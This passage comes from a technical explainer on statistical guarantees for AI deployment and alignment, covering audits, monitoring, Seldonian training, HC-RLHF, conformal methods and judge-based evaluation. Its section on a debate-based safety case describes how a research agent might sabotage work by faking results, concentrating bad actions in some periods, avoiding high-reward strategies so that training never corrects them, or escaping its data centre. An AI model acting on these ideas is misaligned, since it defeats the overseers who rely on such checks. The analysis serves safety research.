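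3. When there are none left, use h to answer the remaining inputs.

The classifier that is always right agrees with h on the training cases. When the search ends, that classifier can disagree with h on at most 5% of the batch, so h answers at most 5% of the batch wrongly, however strange the new inputs are.

The learner also rarely declines familiar inputs. Each round declines more than 5% of the batch, so there are at most 19 rounds. At most 20 classifiers then determine which inputs the learner declines, which leaves at most N^20 possible rules for declining. The chosen rule declines none of the training cases. By the calculation used earlier for models with no training errors, it declines at most

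(20 ln N + ln 20) / n

of new inputs from the training distribution, with 95% confidence. For 1,000 classifiers and 10,000 training cases this is 1.4%. The theorem of Goldwasser and colleagues covers infinite classes too. Both rates shrink roughly in proportion to √(d/n), where d is the VC dimension, a measure of how rich the class is.

Step 2 can be hard to compute because it may have to search an enormous class for a classifier that fits one set of labels on the training cases and the opposite labels on as much of the batch as possible. For linear classifiers, which separate the inputs with a flat boundary, finding the best fit to inconsistent labels is NP-hard. Adam Kalai and Varun Kanade later showed that PQ learning is equivalent to learning with one kind of one-sided noise, so it is feasible only for classes that can feasibly be learned with that noise.

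In 2023, Adam Klivans, Konstantinos Stavropoulos and Arsen Vasilyan introduced testable learning with distribution shift, which accepts or rejects a whole sample from the new distribution. If the test accepts, the classifier probably has a low error rate on that distribution. The test must also be likely to accept when the inputs have not changed. Their algorithms avoid the hard search by assuming a simple training distribution, such as a Gaussian. If two linear classifiers have boundaries through the centre of that distribution and agree on nearly all training inputs, their boundaries must be almost the same. The classifiers can disagree only in the thin wedge between the boundaries, and simple statistics of the new sample can show that few inputs lie in any such wedge. The running time is then polynomial in the number of features and in the inverse of the error rate. For richer classes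 of classifiers, the running time can grow as the number of features raised to a power that depends on the accuracy required.

Neither guarantee prevents a system from declining too much. A PQ learner can decline an entire batch if all its inputs are unfamiliar, and a shift test may reject a sample because of a harmless change. Both guarantees also assume that the right rule is in the class, or close to it, and stays the same. This assumption is plausible for some narrow tasks, but nobody can write down a class that contains the right way to answer every chatbot prompt.

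Dietterich (2021), in *(Some) Steps Toward Trustworthy Machine Learning*, presents a guarantee for inputs from new categories, such as a skin disease that was absent from training. A detector gives each input an anomaly score, and the system declines inputs that score above a threshold. The difficulty is setting the threshold without labelled examples of new categories. The developer has a sample of familiar inputs and a mixed sample in which a share s is novel. If F stands for the share of inputs that score below a given value, then

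F(novel) = (F(mixed) − (1 − s) × F(familiar)) / s.

Dividing by s magnifies the sampling error. Suppose the developer wants 95% confidence of detecting at least 90% of novel inputs, and allows half of the remaining 10% for sampling error. Dietterich's formula then requires about 315,000 inputs in each sample if one in ten mixed inputs is novel, and about 35 million if one in a hundred is. The developer must also know s, which the data do not determine in general. Dietterich mentions estimates that are probably no higher than the true share, but if novel inputs tend to have higher scores, underestimating the share is unsafe because it sets the threshold too high. If the detector cannot tell novel inputs from familiar ones, a system that declines 90% of novel inputs will also decline 90% of familiar ones.

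### Random audits

An operator can also draw test cases from real use instead of trying to predict how inputs will change. Suppose the chatbot company answers two million prompts in November. At the end of the month it picks 3,000 replies with a random number generator, and a panel finds that 45 failed. The Clopper-Pearson method gives a 95% upper bound of about 1.9% on the month's failure rate, or about 38,000 failed replies.

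As with the October list, the random draw alone makes the bound valid, even if the prompts changed every day or had nothing in common with the training data. The company should choose which replies to audit only after the chatbot has written them, so that the model cannot behave better on audited cases, however good it is at recognising tests.

An audit measures an average, so it can miss rare failures and problems in small groups. The bound also assumes that the panel recognises the failures it sees. If the panel notices only half of them, the true failure rate could be about twice the bound.

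Like the October bound, the November one does not extend to the next month, and users have already received the replies it covers. A chatbot's users would not accept the delay of an audit, but some other outputs can be held until the audit is done, so that the guarantee comes before any harm. For example, an insurer could have an AI system draft 10,000 letters and hold them all while someone checks 300 at random. If none of the 300 contains a serious error, the insurer can send the batch with 95% confidence that at most about 1% of the letters contain one.

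### Monitoring that allows repeated looks

An operator who audits continuously will want to look at the results often, but ordinary bounds are valid for only one look. If the operator calculates a new 95% bound every month, the chance that at least one of the year's twelve bounds is false can reach 46%.

A betting argument avoids this problem. The company states that its chatbot fails on at most 2% of replies, and a sceptic starts with one krone and bets against it. The sceptic's money doubles each time an audited reply fails and is multiplied by 0.96/0.98, or about 0.98, each time one passes. If the company is right, the expected change from each bet is zero or negative, whatever happened before.

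Jean Ville proved in 1939 that money which starts at 1, never becomes negative and is never expected to grow has a probability of at most δ of ever reaching 1/δ. To see why for δ = 5%, suppose the sceptic stops as soon as the money reaches 20. The expected amount is still at most 1, so by Markov's inequality the probability of having 20 is at most 1/20. The company can therefore check the sceptic's money after every audit indefinitely and raise an alarm when it reaches 20, with at most a 5% chance of ever raising a false alarm. This holds even if the audited cases are not i.i.d., as long as the chance of failure at each audit, given everything before it, is at most 2%.

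If the failure rate is 4% from the start, the alarm takes about 380 audits, or four days at 100 audits a day. At 10%, it takes about 60 audits. However, a long good record makes the monitor very slow to detect a later rise. If the chatbot fails on only 1% of replies for the first 100 days, the sceptic loses nearly everything, and when the rate then jumps to 4%, winning the money back takes about 174 days. The guarantee against false alarms holds throughout. To reduce the delay, the company can start a new bet every month and divide the 5% chance of a false alarm among the twelve months of a year, which raises the alarm level to 240. Detecting a 4% rate that begins at the start of a month then takes about 690 audits, or seven days, but a jump later in the month may go unnoticed until the next bet begins.

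The same idea gives confidence sequences, which are series of bounds that are all true at once with a stated probability. A crude one allows the bound after t audits to be false with probability δ/(t(t + 1)), because these probabilities add up to δ. After 3,000 audits, Hoeffding's inequality then gives a margin of 5.6 points, compared with 2.2 points for a bound computed only once. Confidence sequences based on bets are usually much narrower. If the failure rate changes over time, a confidence sequence bounds its average so far, which can hide a recent rise.

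Medicine has a strong case for monitoring because patients, equipment and clinical practice all change. In *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025) cite a review that found only 9% of AI-based healthcare tools registered with the FDA, the US regulator, had a plan for surveillance after deployment. They describe current monitoring as manual and sporadic, and warn that averages can hide a decline in one group of patients. They propose separate tests for whether the data have changed and whether performance has dropped by more than a clinically meaningful amount. Separate tests are useful because a change in the data may be harmless, and doctors would learn to ignore alarms if every such change set one off. But the standard tests they list assume i.i.d. data and are designed to be run once, so a hospital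 that runs them every week also needs to correct for repeated testing.

The main obstacle to monitoring is a shortage of confirmed diagnoses. If a hospital can verify 20 randomly chosen cases a week, the sceptic's bet takes about 19 weeks to detect that a misdiagnosis rate has doubled from 2% to 4%. At 1,000 patients a week, there would be about 380 extra misdiagnoses before the alarm, so monitoring can limit how long the harm lasts but can't prevent it entirely.

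*Probabilistic Runtime Verification, Evaluation and Risk Assessment of Visual Deep Learning Systems* (Torpmann-Hagen, Halvorsen and colleagues, 2025) presents a way to estimate a model's accuracy without confirmed answers. It uses a detector that flags unusual, or "shifted", images and corrects for the detector's known error rates. If the detector flags 90% of shifted images and 10% of ordinary ones, and it has flagged 26% of recent images, then about 20% of recent images are shifted. A model with 95% accuracy on ordinary images and 70% on shifted ones would then have an overall accuracy of 90%. On five datasets, such estimates were typically wrong by 1 to 10 percentage points. This method is faster than waiting for biopsies, but its estimates aren't guaranteed, because a new kind of shift could change both the detector's error rates and the model's accuracy.

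### When a guarantee is meaningful in deployment

| Approach | What someone must observe | What is still assumed | When it is true but useless |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reweighting | Inputs from use | Accurate weights; no entirely new inputs; the same relation between inputs and right answers | A few cases hold most of the weight, so sets include everything |
| Limits on change | Nothing from use, though past shifts are a guide | The change stays within the limit | The limit is so wide that sets include everything |
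| Correction after each answer | The right answer after every prediction | Nothing about the inputs | Sets alternate between everything and nothing |
| Declining | Unlabelled inputs from use | The right rule is in the class and stays the same; for new categories, their share is known | The system declines nearly everything |
| Audits and monitoring | Marks for a random sample of real uses | Correct marks; for future uses, that they resemble past ones | The alarm comes after the harm |

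An operator can judge a guarantee by working out the worst outcome it permits under any change its assumptions allow. If that outcome is unacceptable, the guarantee is too weak, even if it is true. Long-run coverage of 90% alone fails this test because it allows the clinic's prediction sets to alternate between including every possible answer and including none. It comes closer to passing if the clinic also limits the size of the sets and measures coverage separately for each week and each group of patients.

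The operator also has to name the evidence for each assumption. For a robust bound, that could be a record of how far the inputs moved in earlier years. Without one, the assumed limit on their movement is only a guess. The November audit needs only a complete list of replies, a sound random number generator and a competent panel. It allows for up to 38,000 failed replies in one month, and the company can decide whether to accept that number.

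## How can a guarantee be stated for alignment?

The November audit counted every failed reply equally, whether the chatbot got a date wrong or told someone how to make a poison. Alignment concerns what a system does to people, and some replies can do far more harm than others. A developer who wants a guarantee therefore has to choose what to bound, and the choice affects which models pass.

### From error rates to harm

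Suppose a developer gives every response a cost, positive if the response is harmful and negative if it is harmless. Of a model's 1,000 responses, 999 have a cost of −1 and one has a cost of 900. The average is (−999 + 900)/1,000, or about −0.1, so the model satisfies a rule that the expected cost must not exceed zero. Other measures of the same responses give quite different results. The maximum cost, for example, is 900.

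| Quantity | Value in the example | Weakness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Expected cost | −0.1 | Harmless responses offset the harmful one |
| Probability of a harmful response | 0.1% | Severity does not count |
| 99th percentile of cost | −1 | Nothing beyond the percentile counts |
| Average cost of the worst 1% of responses | 89.1 | Ten responses determine the figure |

The last of these is the conditional value at risk (CVaR), a measure of tail risk from finance. Two other quantities can't be calculated from a list of costs alone. Regret is the total amount by which a system's decisions turn out worse than those of an ideal system. The false discovery rate is the expected share of unacceptable outputs among those a procedure approves for use.

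A limit on expected cost is common in practice. Safe RLHF (2023) uses separate human comparisons to train a reward model for helpfulness and a cost model for harm. It then trains the chatbot to maximise the reward while keeping the average cost at or below zero. Harmless responses have negative costs, so they can offset harmful ones in the average. Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024) call this weakness "safety compensation" in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*. In one experiment, they started from a model whose average cost was already below zero, although nearly half of its responses were unsafe. More training under the same rule did not make it safer. When they removed the offset by counting every negative cost as zero, the number of unsafe responses fell.

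With that change, the average in the example is 0.9 instead of −0.1. This average is zero only if the model never gives a harmful response. A random sample cannot establish that, so a statistical guarantee would need a small positive limit. We think the change is right for most harms. Letting costs cancel makes sense when one party bears them all, as with money, but it is hard to defend to the one user who got the response with a cost of 900.

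### Returning a safe model or none

Once a developer has chosen a quantity, the training procedure has to respect the limit on it. Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues (2019), in *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines*, proposed placing the requirement on the training algorithm instead of on the model. They named their framework Seldonian, after Hari Seldon, a character in Isaac Asimov's novels. Write D for the data, a(D) for the model that algorithm a produces from them, and g(θ) for a measure of undesirable behaviour that is above zero when model θ behaves unacceptably. The algorithm must satisfy

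P(g(a(D)) ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − δ.

As with the chatbot's bound, the probability is over repeated runs of the whole procedure, each on a new dataset. The expected share of runs that return an unacceptable model is at most δ.

A typical Seldonian algorithm tests a single model. If it instead computed a separate bound for each of N possible models and picked one that passed, the chance of picking one whose bound is false could be as high as Nδ, which is the problem the company had with its 50 versions.

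1. Split the data into two parts.
2. Use one part to choose a candidate that does its job well and seems likely to pass the test.
3. Use the other part to compute an upper bound on g for this candidate, with confidence level 1 − δ.
4. Return the candidate if the bound is at or below zero. Otherwise return "No Solution Found".

An algorithm needs the option of returning no model, because there may be too little data or the user may have asked for something impossible. The framework counts this outcome as safe, which is reasonable if there is something to fall back on, such as a patient's existing treatment. But an algorithm that never returns a model satisfies the requirement, so users need to know how often an algorithm returns one.

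Thomas and colleagues tried the approach on records of 43,303 Brazilian students, predicting their university grades from nine entrance exams. Standard methods predicted grades that were on average too high for men and too low for women. The Seldonian versions kept the difference between the two average errors within 0.05 grade points, with about 95% confidence. Thomas and colleagues also used a simulation of type 1 diabetes, in which the algorithms adjusted the insulin dose before meals. A standard algorithm often proposed changes that made low blood sugar more common, even though its objective penalised this. The Seldonian algorithm never did so in 200 trials, and it could improve the treatment after one to five months of data.

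The user must be able to define the undesirable behaviour. Thomas and colleagues state that the framework does not address behaviour the user never considered. This limitation is modest for a dosing program, but a chatbot can misbehave in ways that nobody has listed.

### High-confidence training from human feedback

Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, applied the framework to language models. Their method, HC-RLHF, keeps the separate reward and cost models of Safe RLHF. Here g(θ) is the expected cost of model θ's responses minus a threshold τ. During training, the algorithm adds a margin to the estimated cost, so that the candidate is more likely to pass the later test. The candidate then answers m held-out prompts, the cost model scores the answers, and the algorithm computes

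U = average cost − τ + t × s/√m,

where s is the standard deviation of the costs and t comes from Student's t distribution. For δ = 0.1 and a large m, t is about 1.28. The algorithm returns the candidate only if U ≤ 0.

The proof looks at how the algorithm can fail. A failure requires a candidate θ with g(θ) > 0 that passes the test, so U ≤ 0. In every such case g(θ) is greater than U, which means that the upper bound is false. Therefore

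P(the algorithm returns an unsafe model) = P(g(θ) > 0 and U ≤ 0) ≤ P(g(θ) > U) ≤ δ.

The last step depends on the split. The held-out prompts did not influence the candidate, so once the candidate is fixed, the m costs are i.i.d. and a valid bound is false with probability at most δ. The argument does not depend on how training works, and any other valid upper bound could replace the t-test.

Chittepu and colleagues trained three small models with 1.5 to 3 billion parameters. HC-RLHF gave fewer harmful responses than Safe RLHF, according to the cost model's scores. They also used another language model to compare the two methods' answers to 100 new prompts. For the Llama model with 3 billion parameters, HC-RLHF won 55 comparisons on helpfulness and lost 30, and it won 46 on harmlessness and lost 29. The harmlessness difference is barely distinguishable from chance. In a test with five increasingly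 strict thresholds, HC-RLHF met all five and Safe RLHF met three, but each result came from a single run.

To check the guarantee, they ran the algorithm 30 times on the smallest model with δ = 0.1, and it never returned an unsafe model. Thirty independent runs without a failure would show with 95% confidence only that the failure rate is below about 9.5%, barely under the promised 10%. These runs were not fully independent, because each resampled its training data from the same collection. The experiment suggests that training produced safe candidates, as judged by the cost model, but since every candidate passed the safety test, it provides no evidence about whether the test would catch an unsafe one.

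The guarantee needs three main assumptions. The first is that sample means are normally distributed, which is usually a good approximation for large samples but can fail badly when harm is rare and severe. Suppose that one response in 4,000 has a cost of 4,400 and all the others have a cost of −1. The expected cost is about +0.1, so the model is unsafe if the threshold is zero. A safety test with 4,000 responses, the number that Chittepu and colleagues used, has a 37% chance of including no high-cost response. Every observed cost is then −1, the standard deviation is zero, and the model passes with an upper bound of −1. The algorithm would return this unsafe model at least 37% of the time, although δ is 10%.

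Hoeffding's inequality avoids this error if the developer knows the highest and lowest possible costs. But when costs can range from −1 to 4,400, a model would need about 22 million test responses to pass, even if every response had a cost of −1. Thomas and colleagues call algorithms that rely on the t-test "quasi-Seldonian". They advise against relabelling such an algorithm as Seldonian by adding the condition that the sums are normally distributed, because real sums are only approximately normal. HC-RLHF's theorem makes essentially this assumption of normality.

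The prompts must also come from the same distribution in testing and in use. Chittepu and colleagues acknowledge that harmful prompts may become more common or users may reword them to avoid detection.

Finally, the guarantee is about a learned cost model, which may not track real harm. HC-RLHF trains this model only on comparisons of which response is more harmful, and adding 5 to every cost would leave the predicted comparisons unchanged. The comparisons therefore don't determine which cost separates harmful responses from harmless ones, but the safety threshold depends on that value.

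### Unsafe models among those returned

The guarantee is that such an algorithm has at most a 10% chance of returning an unsafe model on any run, counting runs in which it returns nothing. The share of unsafe models among those returned also depends on how often training produces unsafe candidates, so a buyer cannot conclude from the guarantee that a model they receive has at most a 10% chance of being unsafe.

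Suppose an unsafe candidate passes the test 10% of the time, the most that δ allows, and a safe one passes 80% of the time.

| Share of candidates that are unsafe | Chance that a run returns an unsafe model | Share of returned models that are unsafe |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 1% | 1.4% |
| 50% | 5% | 11% |
| 90% | 9% | 53% |
| 100% | 10% | 100% |

The guarantee holds in every row. But if every candidate is unsafe, for example because the training data never show the behaviour the developer wants, every model the algorithm returns is unsafe too. Near its end, the published proof of HC-RLHF includes the claim that the candidate itself is safe with probability at least 1 − δ. This does not follow, because an algorithm could produce only unsafe candidates and still satisfy the guarantee by rejecting enough of them. The error does not affect the theorem about what the algorithm returns.

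Repeated attempts make the problem worse. A developer whose model fails the test will probably change something and try again. If all the candidates are unsafe and each attempt uses new test data, the chance that at least one of ten passes is 65%. The developer can divide δ among a planned number of attempts, and should at least report how many were made. A smaller δ also helps. If δ were 0.1% and safe candidates still passed 80% of the time, the third row's share of unsafe models would fall from 53% to about 1%, though this would take more test data.

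### Approving individual outputs

A developer can certify some of a model's outputs, rather than the whole model, and send the rest to a person. *Conformal Alignment* (Gui, Jin and Ren, 2024) presents a method for doing this that guarantees a false discovery rate at or below a chosen level α. In the paper, "alignment" means any property that an output should have, such as agreement between a machine-written X-ray report and a radiologist's.

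Controlling the false discovery rate limits errors among the single diagnoses, which is what a clinic needs if it acts only on those. Ordinary conformal prediction does not provide this limit. In the skin clinic, 90% coverage over all patients allowed a higher error rate among those who got a single diagnosis.

Suppose a hospital has 1,000 new machine-written reports and wants at most 5% of the approved ones to be unacceptable, on average. It also has older scans paired with radiologists' reports.

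1. Have the model write reports for the older scans, and mark each as acceptable or not by comparing it with the radiologist's report.
2. Use some of these cases to train a program that predicts whether a report is acceptable. Set aside the others, say 999, for calibration.
3. Give each new report a p-value, which is one plus the number of unacceptable calibration reports that score at least as high, divided by 1,000.
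4. Sort the new reports by p-value. Find the largest k for which the kth smallest p-value is at most 0.05 × k/1,000, and approve the reports with p-values up to that limit.

For example, suppose 400 new reports and 19 unacceptable calibration reports score above some cutoff. The p-value at the cutoff is 20/1,000, or 0.02, which equals 0.05 × 400/1,000, so the hospital can approve all 400. Judging from the calibration data, about 20 of the 400 are unacceptable, or 5%.

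The proof extends the argument about ranks. If a new report is exchangeable with the calibration reports, the chance that it is unacceptable and has a p-value of at most t is no more than t. When the hospital approves k of m reports, each approved report has a p-value of at most αk/m. An unacceptable one adds 1/k to the share of bad approvals, so each report adds at most (αk/m)(1/k) = α/m to the expected share, and all m reports add at most α. This sketch treats k as fixed, but k depends on the data, which the full proof accounts for.

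Gui and colleagues tested the method on trivia questions, using two 13-billion-parameter language models. The false discovery rate stayed within its target on average over 500 repetitions. With a target of 5%, the method approved about half of the correct answers from LLaMA-2 but almost none from OPT, an older and weaker model. A simpler rule, which approved an answer whenever the model's stated confidence was above 1 − α, let through too many wrong answers and approved fewer correct ones than the conformal method. A few hundred reference cases were enough for the conformal method to work well.

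The method also met its targets on chest X-rays, although it approved a smaller share of the acceptable reports. A program extracted findings from the text of each report, and a report counted as acceptable if at least 12 of 14 findings matched those in the radiologist's report. By this standard, a report could miss a collapsed lung and still be acceptable. Gui and colleagues point out that the program's results can differ from human judgments, and they suggest using human labels instead.

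The false discovery rate has a weakness similar to HC-RLHF's. A batch with no approvals counts as having no bad approvals. If every output in every batch is unacceptable, the method can approve something in one batch out of 20 and still have a false discovery rate of 5%, even though everything it approves is bad. A hospital should therefore track how many reports the method approves and check a random sample of the approved reports.

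### Limiting the worst responses

An approved output can be slightly wrong or very harmful, and the false discovery rate counts both equally. Chen, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Tail Risk Control for Large Language Model Alignment*, bound the severity of the worst cases. If Q(p) is the cost that a share p of responses do not exceed, the conditional value at risk at level β is

CVaR = (1/(1 − β)) × the integral of Q(p) from p = β to 1.

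At β = 0.99, this is the average over the worst 1% of responses. It is never below the 99th percentile, so keeping it under a limit ensures that at most 1% of responses exceed that limit.

One method leaves the model unchanged. It samples several responses to each prompt, uses a program to score each for a harm such as toxicity, and discards those that score above a threshold. If none remain, the system declines to answer. To choose the threshold, the developer pays people to rate the harm in responses to a random sample of prompts. For each prompt and each possible threshold, the method records the highest harm rating among the responses that would remain. Raising the threshold can never lower this rating, so the developer raises the threshold until an upper bound on the conditional value at risk (CVaR) reaches the chosen limit.

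The guarantee is about human ratings, and it holds no matter how badly the program's scores match them. If the match is poor, the system discards more good responses. Chen and colleagues count declining to answer as harmless, so a system that always declines meets any limit. But declining is not harmless to someone who urgently needs medical advice.

The paper's introduction claims a guarantee for finite samples, but its main theorem only gives the stated confidence level in the limit as the number of rated prompts grows. This matters for the worst 1%, because with 1,000 prompts that estimate averages only ten ratings. The paper also covers more cautious bounds that hold for any sample size. One allows for an error of √(ln(2/δ)/2n) in the share of prompts below any given rating. With fewer than about 18,400 rated prompts, this error is above one percentage point at 95% confidence, so the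 bound on the worst 1% is the highest possible rating.

Other methods account for tail risk when choosing prompts or training the model. *Prompt Risk Control*, a 2024 framework reviewed in *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026), selects prompts using statistical upper bounds on average loss or CVaR, without retraining the model. RA-RLHF, also from 2024, trains a model to do better on its worst cases at one fixed level of risk aversion. The method in the 2026 paper trains a single model whose risk aversion the operator can adjust during use. Such training may reduce tail risk, but a guarantee still requires a test on held-out cases.

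Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, compare the distribution of a model's harm scores with that of a reference model. Ideally, the new model would be no more likely than the reference model to exceed any given score. This condition, called first-order stochastic dominance, would rule out accepting a greater chance of severe harm in exchange for many small improvements. In experiments, their method gave less harmful responses than Safe RLHF, including on a set of attacks unlike the training data, and was about as helpful.

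However, the constraint the method uses is weaker than dominance. It compares the two models' costs at each percentile, adds up the gaps where the new model is better, ignores those where it is worse, and requires the total to be large enough. Suppose every response of the reference model has a cost of 1, and the new model is the one from the opening example, with 999 responses at −1 and one at 900. The total gap is 2 × 0.999, or about 2, so the new model satisfies any requirement up to that level. The method can give high percentiles more weight, but even with all the weight on the worst 1%, the total is 1.8, because nine of the ten worst responses improved. A developer who wants protection against a single disastrous response would have to count the percentiles where the new model is worse.

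### Recoverable errors

An average-case guarantee is more useful when people can undo the errors it allows. If an AI research assistant proposes a useless experiment, its users lose some time and can correct the system. If a system that controls a power grid shuts it down, a low average error rate does little to make up for the harm. Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, called a setting low-stakes if a few decisions can do only a little damage.

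Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, express this with regret. Let ρ be the most that a single decision can lose compared with an ideal one, k the number of decisions before the developer retrains the system on its recent behaviour, and T the total number of decisions. With a perfect training signal, the total regret grows no faster than ρk√T, so the average loss per decision shrinks towards zero. If the system still errs on a share ε′ of decisions after training, the bound becomes, up to constant factors,

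ρk√T + ρε′T.

In the long run the second term dominates, and the average loss per decision is at most about ρε′. If the worst decision wastes 1,000 kroner and the error rate is 1%, the bound is about 10 kroner per decision, which a business might accept. If ρ is the value of a city, the bound is about 1% of that value per decision, which is almost no guarantee at all.

Buhl and colleagues use this idea in a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. Theirs covers an AI agent that does research for an AI company and is slightly better at it than people. The danger is that the agent sabotages the research, for instance by faking results. For a fixed period, such as 12 hours, the agent works in a data centre with no outside connection. It then sends back a paper, and the company resets the data centre.

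An ordinary audit would not work here, because people cannot reliably judge the agent's answers. The company instead trains the agent through debate. In the version that Buhl and colleagues have in mind, one AI system breaks its answer into smaller claims, another estimates how likely each claim is to be true, and a human (or a model of one) judges a claim small enough to check. The hope is that honesty is the best strategy for both systems. The safety case then rests on four claims:

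1. Training has brought both systems close to their best strategies.
2. When they play those strategies, the agent errs in at most a share ε′ of cases.
3. Continued training during use keeps the error rate below a slightly higher limit ε.
4. An error rate of ε is too low to cause an unacceptable outcome.

The fourth claim shows how an average-case guarantee could provide safety. Suppose the agent takes n actions in a period, and sabotage needs at least Z bad ones. The expected number of bad actions is at most εn, so by Markov's inequality

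P(at least Z bad actions) ≤ εn/Z.

With 10,000 actions, an error rate of 0.1% and Z = 50, the agent takes at most ten bad actions on average, so the chance of sabotage is at most 20%. Independent errors would almost never reach 50 in one period, but the safety case can't assume independence, because the agent may choose its errors to do as much harm as possible. It could take 50 bad actions in one of every five periods and none in the rest, which still averages ten per period. To lower the bound to one in 1,000, the company needs an error rate of one in 200,000, or a setting in which sabotage takes many more bad actions.

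The company also has the finished paper debated several times and uses it only if it passes every time. This provides limited protection, because a flaw that the judges cannot recognise may survive every debate. The resets matter too, because an agent that could coordinate across periods could spread 50 bad actions over many of them.

Buhl and colleagues say that the argument is not strong with current techniques. The largest gap is in the first claim. An agent might avoid trying strategies that would earn a high reward, so that training never reinforces them. Nobody yet knows how to rule this out. Debaters may also win with arguments whose flaws neither side can find, and the human judges may make systematic mistakes. In experiments, debate has helped judges mainly when the debaters had information that the judges lacked.

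The ε in this argument comes from a theory about training, not from a random sample, and it has no confidence level. The sketch treats each claim as true or false, although Buhl and colleagues would prefer probabilities in a real safety case. For now, the sketch is mainly useful for identifying what a developer would have to prove.

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticises alignment safety cases in general because they tend to justify a system after it has been developed. In established safety-critical industries, engineers use a safety case throughout a system's life to find and reduce hazards. The criticism applies only partly to the debate sketch, because its argument includes training and continued monitoring. But the sketch analyses only the danger of research sabotage in detail, and leaves malicious code and the agent's escape from the data centre to be addressed by similar arguments.

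### When one error is too many

If a single bad action can cause a catastrophe, Z is 1 and the bound becomes εn. Keeping the risk at one in 1,000 over 10,000 actions then requires an error rate of one in ten million. By the rule of three, to show this a developer would need about 30 million independent tests without a failure. The tests would also have to represent the situations in which the system might do harm.

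Continued training cannot solve this problem, because the first error does its damage before the developer can correct it. The third and fourth claims in the debate argument therefore fail. Buhl and colleagues suggest debating candidate actions before the agent carries any of them out. This is like the insurer holding its letters until someone has checked a sample, except that the debates would cover every action. They expect this to solve only part of the problem. A harmful action that looks harmless to the judges would still go ahead, and in this setting a single one is enough to cause the damage.

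## Does a guarantee about a proxy cover what was intended?

HC-RLHF limits the average score of a learned cost model, and several of the larger tests described earlier also used a program to decide which replies were harmful. People can grade thousands of replies but not millions, so larger tests need a judge, which is a language model that grades another model's replies. The judge's grades are a proxy for harm, and a bound on them gives a bound on harm only if someone has measured how the two are related.

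### From flagged replies to harmful ones

Two numbers describe a judge that marks each reply as harmful or harmless. Its sensitivity s is the share of harmful replies that it flags. Its specificity c is the share of harmless replies that it leaves alone. If a share p of all replies is harmful, the judge rightly flags ps of all replies and wrongly flags (1 − p)(1 − c), so the flagged rate is

f = ps + (1 − p)(1 − c).

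Suppose 2% of replies are harmful, and the judge has a sensitivity of 70% and a specificity of 99%. Of 100,000 replies, 2,000 are harmful, and the judge flags 1,400 of them and misses 600. It also flags 980 of the 98,000 harmless ones. The judge therefore flags 2.4% of all replies, but 41% of its flags are false alarms and it misses 30% of the harmful replies.

The 2.4% is close to the true 2% only because the two kinds of error nearly cancel. The same judge would flag 1% of replies if none were harmful, and 7.9% if 10% were. In *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) work out the harm rate at which the error changes direction. For this judge, the flagged rate is too high when the harm rate is below 3.2% and too low when it is above.

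Solving the equation for p gives a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests:

p = (f − (1 − c)) / (s + c − 1).

Here it gives (0.0238 − 0.01)/0.69 = 2%, the correct value. In practice the developer has to estimate s and c from replies that people have also marked. Lee and colleagues derive a confidence interval that allows for the error in those estimates.

For rare harms, this interval can be wider than one obtained without the judge. If people mark 1,000 harmless and 100 harmful replies to calibrate this judge, the margin is about 0.9 percentage points either way, even if the judge then marks an unlimited number of new replies. Nearly all of that margin comes from uncertainty about the judge's specificity. A panel that ignored the judge and marked 1,100 random replies would get a margin of about 0.8 points. So this judge is not worth using for this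 purpose, although it would score respectably on most evaluations.

### When sensitivity changes between models

The correction is appealing because a developer could calibrate the judge once and reuse it for every new model, but this works only if s and c stay the same.

Suppose the company calibrates its judge on the current chatbot, with the figures above, and then tests a new version that gives harmful advice in a more careful tone. Now 3% of replies are harmful, but the judge catches only 40% of them. It flags 2.2% of all replies, which the old calibration converts to an estimated harm rate of 1.7%. The new version appears safer than the old one, but its true harm rate is 50% higher. Small changes in specificity also matter. If specificity on the current chatbot fell from 99% to 98% and nothing else changed, the estimate would rise from 2% to 3.4%.

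In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026), two judges marked the answers of two small models, Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5, to MMLU-Pro questions, for which the right answers are known. Gemma was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen in biology, but the raw marks of one judge, Mistral Large, put it 12.7 points behind. Correcting those marks with one shared calibration increased the error, putting Gemma 33 points behind, with a 95% interval from 19 to 49.

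The cause is the denominator, s + c − 1, known as Youden's index. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that guesses. For Mistral Large it was about 0.38 on Qwen's biology answers but only 0.09 on Gemma's. Dividing by a small number magnifies any mismatch between the calibration and the model under test. Calibrating separately for each model removed the confident wrong answer, but the interval then ran from 64 points behind to 53 points ahead.

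Fiedler recommends reporting each model's index and the difference between the two. In biology, this check would have given a clear warning. In mathematics, the interval for the difference included zero, so there would have been no clear warning, even though the shared correction put Gemma 8.9 points behind when the two models were almost exactly tied. A good result on this check is therefore weak evidence that sharing a calibration is safe.

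### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference, which Anastasios Angelopoulos and others introduced in 2023, does not require stable error rates. It measures the judge's average error afresh on the system under test. The estimate is

(flagged rate over all replies) − (average of judge's mark minus human mark in a random sample),

where a mark is 1 for harmful and 0 for harmless.

Suppose that in December the chatbot company runs its judge on all two million replies, and the judge flags 2.38% of them as harmful. A panel reviews 3,000 replies drawn at random and finds 60 harmful. The judge flagged 71 of the same 3,000, so it overstates the rate by 11/3,000, or about 0.37 percentage points. Subtracting this from 2.38% gives a corrected estimate of 2.01%.

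*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) shows that the estimate is unbiased and derives its variance. The estimate is unbiased for any judge because the average difference in a random sample is an unbiased estimate of the average difference over all replies. For example, if the judge flagged every reply, the correction would cancel its marks and leave the panel's average.

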